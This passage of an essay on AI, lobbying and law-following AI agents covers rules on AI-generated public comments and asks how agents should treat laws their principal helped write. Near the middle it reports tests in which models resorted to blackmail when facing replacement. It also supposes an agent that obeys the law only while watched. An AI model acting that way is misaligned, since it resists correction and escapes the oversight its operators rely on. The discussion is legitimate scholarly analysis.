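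Checking that commenters are human, without asking who they are, would probably pass any of these tests. An agency could also verify names privately and let people comment under a pseudonym, but a court would probably want evidence that fake identities were a real problem and that the agency kept the data safe. A rule requiring every commenter's name to appear online would be the hardest to defend.

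### Limits on the number of submissions

Suppose the EPA accepts only one comment per person on its leaf-blower rule but lets people add new evidence later. This limit applies regardless of what a comment says, so a court would probably use the intermediate test. The court might instead use a more lenient test, because the government opened the comment process for a particular purpose, and ask only whether the limit was reasonable and treated all viewpoints alike. The limit would probably pass either test, but the agency would also need to show that it complies with the Administrative Procedure Act.

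A cap on the total number of comments would be much harder to defend. If the EPA stopped accepting comments after the first 1,000, it would turn people away merely because others had written first. Each of 40,000 people who sign the same letter has a right to petition. Grouping their letters would save the agency work without rejecting anyone.

Even a lawful limit on the number of comments might do little to restrain companies. The manufacturer could put all its objections into one long comment and ask its suppliers, dealers and trade association to file their own. A page limit would restrict the manufacturer more, but it could keep out test data that the EPA needs. It would also hurt a neighborhood group that had collected a hundred pages of exhaust readings.

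### Using someone else's name

The right to petition does not include a right to sign for someone else. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that the First Amendment protects some lies, but the justices accepted that the government can still punish fraud and many false statements to officials. A federal statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a material false statement to a federal agency. Someone who files a comment in a dead person's name could break this law whether or not they used AI.

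Invented names are a harder case. *McIntyre* suggests that a neighbor can sign one comment "Concerned Mother", but it gives much less support to a student who submits millions of comments under different invented names. The student deceives the agency about how many people agree, even though he steals nobody's identity.

Proving who knew about a fraud is difficult too, as it was in the net neutrality case. A law could require contractors that collect comments to keep proof that each person agreed to the text, and to produce it when an agency asks. This would put little burden on an honest campaign, and the agency would not have to investigate every commenter.

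### Laws on AI-generated comments

Cabaldon's California bill, SB 1159, became law on September 30, 2026. The Assembly voted 74 to 0 for it, and the Senate voted 37 to 0 on final approval, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), excludes AI systems from the terms "person" and "member of the public" in the state's laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking, environmental review and coastal planning. The law should take effect in January 2027.

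Legislators narrowed the bill before they passed it. People may use AI for their own dealings with an agency if the "volume and frequency" are reasonably consistent with ordinary participation. The law also forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a real person took part. Older California laws did not fully cover such conduct. One bans impersonation with intent to steal or defraud, as GovBuddy's *SB 11* (2024) notes, and another bans deceptive bots only in sales and elections. But the new ban applies only to AI use, so it would not cover a comment that someone forged without AI. Its section of the law also sets no penalty.

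Before the final vote, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection conceded that the bill's effect was unclear, because no agency treats AI as a person. Local governments supported the bill because they feared that automated requests would overwhelm their staff. Oakland Privacy objected that officials would have to guess which comments came from AI, and that Californians can use an alias at local meetings. The First Amendment Coalition worried about the bill's effect on researchers who use AI to send the same records request to many agencies. The exception for a person's own use addresses part of this concern, but the number of requests an ordinary person sends is hard to determine.

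The law lets agencies use the detection tools that California requires large AI companies to provide. The committee described these tools as covering audio, images and video, so they could detect a fake speaker on a video call but probably not an AI-written email.

Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana introduced the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 13, and it went to the House oversight committee, according to the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us (2026). Agencies would have to verify, as far as possible, that a human submitted each electronic comment. They would also label mass comments and could post one copy with the number of similar ones they received. Because the agency would apply the label, the bill would not force commenters to describe their own speech.

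The bill covers "substantively identical" comments as well as exact copies, so rewording comments with AI would not necessarily hide a campaign. It defines a comment as computer-generated if software primarily produced its "substance". On a natural reading, the substance of the neighbor's comment would still be her own exhaust measurements, even if AI had turned them into paragraphs. Each agency would set its own policy on computer-generated comments within a year, and the bill does not require them to discard such comments. The Government Accountability Office would report on how common these comments are and what effect they have. A person who pastes in AI text would pass the human check, so the check would mainly stop automated submission.

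SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) quotes a report that Ohio regulators have done little about comments submitted in the names of people who did not authorize them or do not exist.

### Narrower bills and fuller disclosure

Sanders and Schneier argue that governments should apply old remedies for lobbying instead of trying to detect AI. They want legislatures to rely less on huge bills that must pass by a deadline, because members can't easily reject one harmful provision without endangering the rest. They also want more time between amendments and votes, so that outsiders can find out who benefits.

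Neither change restricts anyone's right to petition, because a legislature would only be changing its own procedures. But some provisions pass only as part of a large bill, so narrower bills might mean fewer compromises. Narrower bills also wouldn't stop every disguised favor. The Schneier on Security essay describes a 2013 Massachusetts student privacy bill that had a single, popular subject, but Microsoft's lobbyists had requested it to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. Most state constitutions already limit bills to one subject, and lobbyists still supply many state bills.

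Fuller disclosure would have helped more with the Massachusetts bill. Sanders and Schneier propose requiring lobbyists to publish, within a few days of a meeting, a short summary of what they asked for and why they think it serves the public. State rules are much weaker. When they wrote, North Dakota required reports only once a year, and nine states did not require lobbyists to report their pay. Many states also exempt public testimony from lobbying reports.

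This proposal goes further than the law in *Harriss*, which mainly covered names and money. A court would probably accept a duty to report the topic of a meeting and the change a lobbyist requested. It might be more skeptical of a duty to explain why the request is good for the public, because that compels lobbyists to make an argument. Publishing a lobbyist's exact proposed wording might be more useful anyway, because anyone could compare it with the final bill.

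Disclosure rules can also burden small groups more than large companies. If reporting costs 5,000 dollars a year, that is 0.1 percent of a 5-million-dollar lobbying budget and 25 percent of a 20,000-dollar one. Exempting groups below a threshold would protect the smallest ones, although a large campaign could split itself up to qualify. AI should make the forms cheaper to fill out, which weakens this objection, but lower costs don't help a volunteer who stays silent because she fears a fine for a mistake, or because her employer might see her name.

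### The European Union's approach

The European Union regulates lobbying largely by controlling access to officials. Its Transparency Register lists lobbying organizations along with their clients, estimated spending and the laws they hope to influence. The 2021 agreement behind the register binds only the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, so lobbying without registering is not an offense. But an unregistered lobbyist generally can't meet a commissioner or get a long-term pass to the Parliament. Registered lobbyists must follow a code of conduct that requires them to say whom they represent, and the EU can remove those who break the code from the register.

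An American agency could probably set similar conditions for private meetings, since *Knight* lets officials choose whom to consult. The EU register also exempts people who act in a strictly personal capacity, so a neighbor with a complaint about leaf blowers would not have to register. That exemption avoids much of the problem that worried Douglas.

EU institutions publish more about individual meetings with lobbyists than Congress does. The Commission lists its senior officials' meetings, and members of the Parliament must publish theirs. Researchers used the Commission's list to calculate industry's share of its meetings about AI. American lobbying reports list the issues a lobbyist raised and the chamber or agency contacted, but not the individual officials.

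The European Commission requires people to log in to respond to online consultations but lets them keep their names off the published response. The EU's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. It exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility, so a lobbyist's position paper would usually need no label.

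The register depends heavily on what lobbyists report about themselves. In 2024 the EU's auditors also criticized it for leaving out unplanned meetings, phone calls and emails. So an unregistered company could still email AI-written amendments to every member of the Parliament.

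## What happens to law as a standard when an AI's principal can change it

Most lobbying is lawful, so a law-following agent could help the manufacturer loosen the leaf-blower limit and would then obey whatever limit resulted. The proposal to hold AI to the law therefore depends on who can change the limit and how easily.

### The case for law over developers' values

A developer that wants its AI to refuse some requests has to choose a source for the limits. One option is the developer's own values, and O'Keefe and colleagues use an episode with Google's Gemini to illustrate the trouble with it. In early 2024, Gemini's image generator drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a "white couple", although it drew couples of other races. Google said it had not intended this, but many people concluded that a small group of employees with similar politics was deciding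 how everyone's AI would behave. An agent limited only by its user's wishes would avoid that problem, but it would also help with fraud.

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer to take the limits from law, mainly because law is more legitimate than morality as a source. In the United States, two chambers with different electorates have to agree on a statute, and courts can strike it down if it violates constitutional rights. People also largely agree on where to find the law, but no list of moral principles is as widely accepted. Legal rules are usually clearer than moral ones, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean. An agent can look up the exhaust limit for a leaf blower, but it would have to guess what treating the neighbors fairly requires.

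O'Keefe and colleagues call the law's moral legitimacy "not perfect" and claim only that no other single source of values has more of it. They don't propose law as the only limit, and they leave room for agents to reason morally. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats law as a lower bound, and it bases the law's authority on legitimate lawmaking that is, at least ideally, open to the public.

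Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, agrees that law is a democratically sanctioned limit, but objects that it only partly reflects a social consensus. Even without lobbyists using AI, laws can lag behind society, favor dominant groups and conflict between countries.

### Law as information about what people value

In a 2023 paper on AI lobbying, Nay also discusses alignment, arguing that AI can learn what a society values from its laws. A ban on using a phone while driving, for example, suggests that people think the risk of a crash outweighs the convenience. Drawing on the legal scholar Richard McAdams, Nay argues that statutes are better evidence of public attitudes than polls. Legislators can lose their jobs if they misjudge public opinion, so they have good reason to study it, and they legislate on many subjects that pollsters never ask about.

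Nay thinks law can serve as a standard for AI only while people make it. If AI began to influence law in ways nobody intended, an AI that learned from the law would partly be learning from other AI. Nay considers law the only democratically legitimate means of aligning AI with society, and AI influence would corrupt it. This could happen even if no AI wanted power. Lobbyists might check AI drafts less and less, so that many small suggestions moved policy in a direction no one had chosen. Nay's sample letter for Alkermes, which asked for the wrong changes, is a small example of an unintended suggestion.

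Nay would reserve lawmaking for people, but that boundary is already hard to draw because some state legislators ask chatbots for first drafts of bills. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects future AI agents to be bound by law in practice, to use contracts and courts, and to help write and enforce the rules. Kolt thinks people and AI may reshape the law together, and hopes that this can preserve or even strengthen human control.

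The law also becomes less informative when an agent lobbies for exactly what its principal wants, as our manufacturer's does, though Nay's worry doesn't strictly cover this case. An exemption for small engines suggests that the public tolerates their exhaust, when perhaps one company wanted the exemption and hardly anyone else knew about it. McAdams's reasoning is also weakest here, because legislators don't lose their seats over a definition that voters have never heard of. So it matters whose intentions the law reflects, as well as whether a person or an AI wrote it.

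### From lobbying to permission

Suppose a statute limits exhaust from engines of "25 cubic centimeters or more". A manufacturer's best-selling model has an engine of exactly 25 cubic centimeters, and its exhaust exceeds the limit. The manufacturer tells its law-following agent to offer the model to retailers, and the agent refuses.

The manufacturer then asks the agent to get the wording changed to "more than 25". The request is lawful, so the agent has no legal reason to refuse. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that an agent should be loyal to its principal except where its actions would violate the law, and a loyal agent tries to do the job well. The agent finds a sympathetic legislator, drafts the amendment and prepares a page of figures on jobs at the factory. If the amendment passes, the agent checks the statute again and offers the model to retailers.

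Nobody has broken the law or deceived anyone, and the agent has followed its design throughout. But it now helps to sell an engine that it refused to sell before, even though the engine's exhaust hasn't changed.

The problem here arises because the agent keeps up with the law, whereas people usually worry that law changes too slowly to keep up with technology. Kolt and colleagues count it as an advantage that existing procedures for amending and repealing rules update the standard "automatically". They also point out that some technical methods can quickly add or remove limits in response to a new law. An agent that looks up the current statute could use the exemption on the day it takes effect. One that relied on old training data might keep refusing, which would protect the neighbors in this case, but it would also miss any new limit.

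An agent that follows only the exact words of a law may find a plan that technically complies but defeats the law's purpose. Hernandez Delgado criticizes O'Keefe and colleagues for leaving the choice between following the words and following the purpose largely unexplored. Following the purpose requires moral or social judgment, which in Hernandez Delgado's view leads back to value alignment. That goes a little too far, because judges look for a law's purpose in its text and history, which is a narrower task than deciding what is good. But reading for purpose helps most against accidental loopholes. Once legislators have deliberately exempted the 25-cubic-centimeter engine, letting companies sell it is part of the law's purpose.

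### Why better compliance could mean more lobbying

Law-following agents would also make a change in the law more valuable. Suppose the banned model would earn the manufacturer 10 million dollars a year, and selling it illegally would carry a one-in-five chance of a 5-million-dollar fine. With an AI henchman willing to break the law, the manufacturer would expect to make 9 million anyway, so a legal exemption would be worth only 1 million more. With a law-following agent, and no employee willing to break the law instead, the manufacturer earns nothing from the model until the law changes. The exemption is then worth the full 10 million. (These numbers are invented.)

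The neighbors are still better off with the law-following agent. A henchman would sell the blowers without asking anyone, while the law-following agent would need an exemption, which requires a public decision that the neighbors can oppose. But they should expect a harder fight over the wording.

All of this assumes that developers can build agents that reliably follow the law. Hernandez Delgado doubts it, citing Anthropic's 2025 tests of 16 models in simulated companies. Models from every developer resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail in at least some cases when they faced replacement or a conflict over goals, and explicit prohibitions only partly stopped them. An agent that only appeared to follow the law might sell the engine before the amendment passed, as soon as no one was watching.

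### If governments need people less

Elections are only one reason that governments respond to the public. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states also need people to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and mostly obey the law without being forced. They expect this dependence to weaken if AI takes over most work, including that of officials and soldiers. They mainly compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the people who matter most to them.

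In the leaf-blower case, a legislator now has reason to care about a million neighbors because they vote, staff local businesses and fund the government through taxes. If a few AI companies paid most of the taxes, the neighbors would still have their votes, but the legislator would depend less on their work and taxes. An AI would then learn less from statutes about what the public values, even if elections continued as before.

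Kulveit and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which companies use economic power to shape policy, which brings them more economic power. They mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing both governments and public attitudes. They add that society could drift away from what people want even if every AI system followed its instructions. Law-following agents would be an example if companies kept winning small changes in the law and the agents obeyed each new version.

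This is a forecast about a much more automated economy, and the comparison with oil states has exceptions. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for their shared assumption that technological progress will continue without interruption. The sequence from lobbying to permission doesn't depend on that assumption, because it needs only an agent that can draft an amendment and read a statute, and a legislature that sometimes gives companies what they ask for.

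### How much of this is new

There is little evidence so far that AI has sped up the passage of laws, and long before AI, companies helped write the rules their employees worked under. But employees apply rules less uniformly than software does. An engineer who thinks the new exemption is dangerous can object, resign or call a reporter. If the manufacturer replaces her with an agent whose only limit is the law, that check disappears. In the proceedings of the 2025 workshop on law-following AI, O'Keefe and colleagues note that legal rules can contain choices between the interests of consumers and corporations, and that law-following AI would carry out those choices automatically and on a large scale.

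Opponents of the manufacturer can use AI too. Nay hoped that cheaper lobbying would help non-profits and citizens most, and a competitor with a cleaner engine would have reasons to fight the exemption. If they defeat it, the manufacturer's agent still has to refuse. This is a good reply for major disputes, where several sides are paying attention, but it is less convincing for a two-word change that only one company is looking for.

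Letting developers' values set the limit also has a serious weakness. A company has no need to persuade Congress, because the developer can change the limit by itself, either at a large customer's request or for its own profit. Kolt and colleagues complain that developers often make such choices without much public input or scrutiny. A bad exemption at least appears in a published statute, and the neighbors can campaign for its repeal, but they have no comparable right to demand a change in a developer's instructions to its model.

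Limiting the agent by both the law and the developer's rules would help, since a developer's rule might still stop the agent after a company had weakened the law. But the developer would then have the final say wherever the law had been weakened, and O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to reduce that power.

### Which laws are most exposed

The worry applies much more to some laws than to others. The ranking below is an inference from how American law changes, because nobody has measured it directly.

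| Kind of law | What it takes to loosen it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional rights | An amendment or a new reading by the Supreme Court | Low |
| Core criminal law, such as murder and theft | A vote that few legislators would want to defend | Low |
| Technical limits, such as the exhaust number | An agency decision, often based on companies' own data | High |
| Exemptions and definitions | A few words in a long bill | High |
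| Open standards, such as "reasonable steps" | Company practice that courts come to accept | High |

An amendment to the U.S. Constitution normally needs two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and easier drafting doesn't supply those votes. Changes to the law of murder or theft attract attention. O'Keefe and colleagues consider these foundational laws, together with basic tort law, much more important for AI to follow than niche ones. So the laws central to their proposal are mostly those a company would find hardest to change.

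The separation is not complete, because many American criminal statutes punish people who knowingly violate an agency's rules. If the agency loosens a rule, the crime covers less even though the statute hasn't changed. A company's agent would also probably spend far more time on product standards, taxes and disclosure rules than on anything close to murder.

Open-ended legal standards may be the easiest to change, because a company can change them without winning a vote. If courts came to accept a burn-prevention policy that a manufacturer's AI agent wrote, the agent would be following a legal standard it had written itself.

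Courts can also change the limit. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that if one trial judge's interpretation bound every law-following agent, that judge's mistakes would have much larger effects, and judges would face more pressure. They suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of trial judges chosen at random from around the country. A company could then no longer pick a sympathetic judge, but it could still appeal.

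### When the principal is the government

O'Keefe and colleagues care most about AI agents in government, but some government principals can change the rules themselves. If an EPA official wants an agent to approve an engine that exceeds the emissions limit, the agency may be able to relax the limit, sometimes without taking public comments first.

The president has an even more direct route, because the executive branch can issue legal interpretations that bind its own officials, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Some of the questions these interpretations address are unlikely ever to reach a court. If an AI agent treated the interpretations as law, a new memo could permit something the agent had refused to do the day before, but if it rejected them, it might interfere with the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. O'Keefe and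 colleagues leave this conflict unresolved.

Even so, a memo can't repeal a statute or a constitutional right. An agent that gave more weight to those sources would be harder for an administration to redirect than one that accepted its principal's reading of the law.

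## Whether an AI should discount laws its own principal helped to write

Suppose a state limits exhaust from leaf blowers, and a manufacturer's lawyers draft an exemption for blowers "sold for agricultural use", which they say will protect family farms. The legislature enacts it, and the manufacturer tells its AI agent to sell its dirtiest model under the exemption. An almond grower places an order. The agent could treat the exemption like any other law and fill the order, or it could discount the exemption, that is, give a valid law less weight or read it more narrowly because of how it was made.

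The answer may depend on what the manufacturer did to win the exemption.

| What the manufacturer did | Legal? | Is the exemption valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Testified for it under its own name | Yes | Yes |
| Gave the text to a legislator, who presented it as their own | Usually | Yes |
| Sent 5,000 letters in the names of farmers who never wrote them | Often not | Almost certainly, until repeal |
| Bribed the committee chair | No | Probably, until repeal |

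In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the U.S. Supreme Court faced a more extreme case than the one in the last row. Georgia had sold a huge area of land cheaply to companies that had bribed most of the legislators who voted for the sale. In a dispute between two later buyers, the Court would not treat the law authorizing the sale as void. Chief Justice Marshall asked how many members would have to be corrupt, and whether undue influence short of a bribe would count. A new legislature had repealed that law, but the Court held that the repeal could not take land from people who had bought it in good faith.

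The American Prospect (1991) criticized a later decision, *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising*, for exempting deals between companies and officials from antitrust law even when an official profits personally. Prosecutors can still charge both sides with bribery, but a conviction does not repeal the law the deal produced.

### Permissions and prohibitions

The farm exemption allows the sale but doesn't require it. If the agent turns the almond grower away, nobody has broken the law. But the agent has refused a lawful order, and a law-following AI is supposed to refuse only unlawful ones.

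Discounting a prohibition is much more serious than discounting a permission. Suppose the manufacturer had instead lobbied for a ban on blowers without an expensive muffler, mainly because a small competitor couldn't afford it, and a year later the manufacturer's own muffler supplier went out of business. If the manufacturer's agent discounted the ban as a favor to special interests, it would sell illegal blowers, and the manufacturer would escape a law it had lobbied to impose on others. So any rule for discounting laws would have to be limited to permissions, or the agent would no longer be following the law.

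This distinction is more complicated for an AI that works for the government, because refusing to use a permission is lawful only for someone who is free not to use it. Suppose a state office uses AI to decide which farms qualify for the exemption. If the AI rejects a qualified farm because it distrusts the exemption's origin, it denies the farm a legal entitlement.

### Following every valid law

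The simplest policy is to fill the almond grower's order no matter how the manufacturer won the exemption. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that officials identify valid law by criteria they share, such as passage by both chambers and the governor's signature. The exemption meets these criteria regardless of who drafted it. Joseph Raz took the stricter view that one can always establish what the law is without making a moral argument. Both were legal positivists, who separate a law's validity from its merit.

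But neither Hart nor Raz thought that a law's validity settles whether to obey it. Hart wanted people to be able to say that a law is valid but too wicked to obey. Raz denied that there is a general duty to obey the law, even in a good legal system. Their theories explain how the agent can recognize the exemption as valid law, but not why it should use the exemption.

Jeremy Waldron offers a better reason in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), which argues that people who disagree about justice still need common rules, and that a vote among their representatives respects each person's opinion. Someone who ignores the result because they think it unwise puts their own judgment above everyone else's. This is a strong argument for relying on the exemption if the manufacturer lobbied openly and the legislature debated the exemption. The argument is weaker if hardly anyone who voted knew what the exemption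 would do, though a legislator who votes for a long bill without reading it still chooses to accept what is in it.

The exemption may also be part of a compromise. *Judges as Honest Agents* (Easterbrook, 2010) points out that legislatures enact laws as packages. For example, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 reversed several court decisions that had favored employers, but it also capped damages, and the parts that helped workers could not have passed without those that helped employers. Legislators from farming districts may likewise have accepted the exhaust limit only because of the exemption. An agent that enforced the limit and ignored the exemption would then be following a different law from the one the legislature passed.

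Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, also explains why people who interpret statutes should have less freedom than a personal assistant. An assistant told to cancel lunch with the wrong person should work out what the boss meant, because there is one boss with one aim. A statute has many authors with conflicting aims, and the businesses it regulates may be hostile to it. If they could adapt its commands to their own objectives, they would probably undermine it. A company's AI agent acts for one of those businesses, so this is a good reason not to let the agent make exceptions to a prohibition. It is a much weaker reason to object when the agent declines to do something the law permits, since selling fewer dirty blowers doesn't undermine an exhaust limit.

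### Judging a law by its origin

An agent that discounts laws based on their origin needs a standard for how much influence is too much. If it discounted every law that involved lobbying, it would discount much of the statute book. Hundreds of groups, for example, sent requests to the Senate committee that worked on the 2009 health bill.

Elhauge argues that interest group theory can't supply this standard. He examined proposals by legal scholars, including Easterbrook and Jonathan Macey, that judges should defer less to legislatures because organized groups have too much influence. Calling a group's influence excessive requires a view of what the group deserved to get. Someone who thinks farmers need cheap blowers will see the exemption as ordinary advocacy, while someone with asthma may see it as capture. People who criticize the process for excessive influence may therefore simply disagree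 with the law it produced.

Scholars don't agree on which governments are more open to influence. Elhauge notes that Richard Posner wrote in 1985 that states are easier to capture than the federal government because they are smaller. A year later, Posner wrote that states are harder to capture because people can more easily leave a small state that exploits them. An agent would have trouble deciding whether to trust our state's exemption more or less than a federal one.

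Elhauge's other main objection is that a defect in legislatures doesn't show that courts would do better, because interest groups influence litigation too. The objection applies at least as strongly to AI developers. If a developer wrote the rule for discounting laws, companies would have a reason to lobby the developer, and the developer has interests of its own. For example, if Anthropic lobbied for a law that requires safety tests, and Claude discounted every law that Anthropic helped to write, Claude would give less weight to the tests.

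A narrower rule would apply only to permissions that the agent's own principal drafted. The agent could often check this in the company's files, without judging the legislature. But the manufacturer's three competitors could still sell dirty blowers under the exemption, so the neighbors' air would be nearly as polluted. The manufacturer could also easily avoid the rule by having its trade association draft the text, or by keeping the drafts away from the agent that handles sales.

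The case for discounting is stronger if the agent finds proof of a crime, such as records of the bribe or the forged letters. Even then, the agent doesn't have to disregard the exemption. Helping the manufacturer hide the crime could itself be illegal, and so could some ways of handling the profits. So a law-following agent should stop and consult a lawyer before it sells anything, even if it accepts that the exemption is valid.

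Contract law also suggests that someone other than the agent should undo the exemption. A contract obtained by fraud is generally voidable, meaning the deceived side can cancel it. Here the manufacturer deceived the legislature, so the legislature should decide whether to repeal the exemption. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the contract rule when they suggest that courts could set aside government directives that come from AI henchmen. A state could similarly let courts suspend exemptions that companies won by fraud. Judges who can hear evidence from both sides would then decide, but this would probably require new law, given how reluctant the Court was in *Fletcher*.

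### Reading the exemption narrowly

The agent could accept the exemption for an almond grower, who clearly uses a blower for agriculture, but refuse to extend it to doubtful cases, such as a homeowner with three apple trees.

In *The Court and the Economic System* (1984), Easterbrook, then a professor, argued that judges should recognize when a statute is a deal between interest groups and enforce the deal without extending it. A student article, *Judge Frank H. Easterbrook* (1988), illustrates this with an imaginary law that requires the best airbags available in 1987. Three years later someone invents a better airbag, and a consumer group asks a court to require it. On Easterbrook's approach the court would refuse, because the deal gave safety groups the 1987 airbags and spared car companies from having to install later ones.

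The same approach would let the manufacturer sell to almond growers but not to homeowners, but in the airbag example it helps the industry. Enforcing a deal strictly favors whichever side wants the law to go no further than its text, so it isn't a general remedy for corporate influence. Easterbrook also didn't want judges to improve deals they disliked, and in a later essay (Easterbrook 1991) he doubted that they are able or authorized to nudge a compromise toward the public good.

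Macey (1986), in *Promoting Public-Regarding Legislation Through Statutory Interpretation*, proposed that judges enforce statutes as written when they openly favor a group. When a statute presents a private deal as a public benefit, judges should read any doubtful words in the way that serves the stated benefit. If the manufacturer said that its exemption would protect family farms, a court should choose the reading that protects family farms, even if the manufacturer wanted to sell to everyone. Companies would then get less from disguised deals and have more reason to state openly what they want.

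Macey's method fits the case of hidden authorship well, because the agent needs only the statute and its stated purpose and doesn't have to find out who wrote the text. O'Keefe and colleagues ask in their workshop proceedings whether a law-following AI should interpret laws by their text or by their purpose. Macey's method gives one answer, which is to start with the text and use the public purpose only to settle doubts. But a company that knew this could write a broader purpose into the bill, such as "supporting outdoor businesses".

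A maxim of contract law supports the same conclusion. When a term has two reasonable meanings, courts often prefer the one that is worse for the side that wrote it, since that side could have been clearer. Courts commonly do this with insurance policies, which customers can rarely negotiate. The maxim fits a statute less well, because the legislature adopted the manufacturer's words as its own.

Courts have sometimes read special privileges narrowly. In *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837), a company argued that its charter to run a toll bridge implicitly barred the state from allowing a competing one. The Supreme Court read the charter's silence against the company and in favor of the public. But in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2018), the Court rejected the idea that exemptions from a federal wage law should be read narrowly, and said they should be read fairly. An agent that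 read every exemption narrowly would therefore often get the law wrong.

An agent can be careful without misreading the law. Suppose it normally refuses a sale if it thinks a court is more than 20 percent likely to find the sale illegal, but lowers this limit to 5 percent for sales that rely on exemptions its principal drafted. The estimates below are invented.

| Buyer | Chance that the sale is illegal | Usual limit (20%) | Stricter limit (5%) |
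|---|---|---|---|
| Almond grower | 1% | Sell | Sell |
| Landscaper who also tends two orchards | 12% | Sell | Refuse |
| Homeowner with three apple trees | 70% | Refuse | Refuse |

The stricter limit affects only the doubtful sale to the landscaper. It is reasonable because a company that drafts its own exemption can leave a term vague on purpose and benefit from the doubt later. However, the agent will refuse some sales that a court would have allowed.

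It would be better still to apply the stricter limit to any doubtful exemption that benefits the principal, whoever drafted it. Authorship is easy to hide, but the agent nearly always knows who benefits. A good lawyer would also advise caution about self-interested readings of the law, and this approach doesn't treat any law as less legitimate than another.

### What an agent may assume about its own influence

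These estimates depend on predicting what a court would do, and an agent that can influence the court might predict that it will succeed in doing so. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open what an agent may assume about this power. It shouldn't be allowed to assume that it will bribe or threaten judges, hide evidence, lie under oath, or persuade the president to pardon it. These acts may affect the outcome of a case but don't seem to affect whether the conduct was legal.

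They compare the problem to one that federal judges already face. When a federal court has to apply state law to a question the state's courts haven't settled, it predicts how the state's highest court would rule. Lawyers call this an "Erie guess," after a 1938 case. The court can base its prediction on earlier decisions and good legal arguments, but not on the fact that the justice with the deciding vote is easy to bribe.

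The pardon is the most useful example because asking for one is usually legal. It is still disqualified, because a pardon spares someone punishment without making the act lawful. For the same reason, the agent shouldn't sell to homeowners on the expectation that no neighbor can afford to sue. It also shouldn't treat those sales as lawful now because courts might accept them once every manufacturer sells to homeowners.

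O'Keefe and colleagues discuss only courts, so extending their point to legislatures is an inference. If the farm exemption is still in committee, the agent should refuse to sell until the exemption passes, even if it puts the chance of passage at 95 percent, because a likely future law is not yet law. Once the exemption is in force, the agent also shouldn't read "agricultural use" to include homeowners just because its lobbyists could get a clarifying amendment next year.

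Easterbrook argues that a judge who is confident that Congress would enact something is mostly revealing that he favors it. In 1977, for example, the Supreme Court held that only direct buyers can sue companies that fix prices, and Justice Brennan predicted in dissent that Congress would soon let other buyers sue. Congress had not done so by 2010, when Easterbrook wrote. A company's agent would have an even stronger motive to predict the law its principal wants, which is a reason to be strict about relying on such predictions.

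Some of these predictions come true, at least in part. Easterbrook also discusses a 1991 case in which the Court refused to make the losing side pay for the winner's expert witnesses in a civil rights suit. Congress changed the rule later that year, but only for certain kinds of civil rights suits, which did not include the kind in that case. Even a good forecast can miss details like this, and those details would determine whether a particular sale was legal.

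Bribing a judge doesn't make past conduct legal, but winning a vote in a legislature changes the law. The extension therefore restrains the agent only until the exemption passes.

### Rules for the agent's own lobbying

A developer could leave the exemption alone and limit what the agent does to obtain it. For example, the agent could tell officials whom it works for and refuse to write in other people's names or disguise what a provision does. It wouldn't have to guess about the legislature's motives, because an agent that drafts an amendment knows what the words are meant to do and who asked for them.

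AI developers have already set some rules of this kind. An earlier Anthropic usage policy banned using its products to lobby legislators, officials or agencies on policy, including by contacting them directly. In 2025, Anthropic said it was reconsidering its broad restrictions on lobbying and campaign content. *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (BrainAI Pro, 2025) reports that the new rules prohibit political uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes, or target voters and campaigns. Anthropic's separate guidance on AI agents bars spamming government services, impersonating people without their consent and automating influence operations.

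ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms of use, reports that OpenAI prohibits covert influence operations and content for astroturfing. OpenAI's October 2025 policies also prohibited lobbying.

A complete ban on lobbying by AI would have kept the agent from drafting the farm exemption, but it would also have kept the neighbors from using AI to lobby, and the manufacturer could go back to its lawyers. Anthropic's narrower rules, which allow the manufacturer's open testimony but forbid the forged letters, therefore seem better.

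Hidden authorship is harder to deal with. The agent can put its client's name on the draft, but the legislator can delete it before showing the text to colleagues. The agent could also attach a plain explanation of who would benefit, and refuse to write a summary that leaves this out. A developer could test whether the agent refuses by asking it to summarize a long bill for legislators without mentioning its farm exemption. It would still take judgment to decide whether an incomplete summary is deceptive, since every summary leaves something out.

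The right to petition doesn't restrict a developer's rules, but those rules would not apply to human lobbyists or to companies that use models without similar limits. The manufacturer could use either to win its exemption, then give its sales agent a statute with no sign of how it came about. So limits on lobbying can reduce the number of laws that companies win by deception, but the sales agent still needs a way to decide what to do with such a law.

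### Limits that no statute can lift

An agent could also have a few ethical limits that apply whatever the law permits. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) call some value-alignment "probably desirable" because nobody thinks law is a complete guide to morality, but they warn against relying too heavily on value-alignment.

Suppose the legislature also ends the manufacturer's duty to warn customers about hot mufflers and protects it from lawsuits over burns. A father asks the manufacturer's AI sales agent whether the muffler could burn his daughter, and the manufacturer has told the agent to say that it stays cool. A limit against hiding a serious danger from the person who faces it would make the agent refuse to lie. The limit would apply whether the manufacturer had lobbied openly or bribed someone, so the agent wouldn't have to investigate how the law was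 passed.

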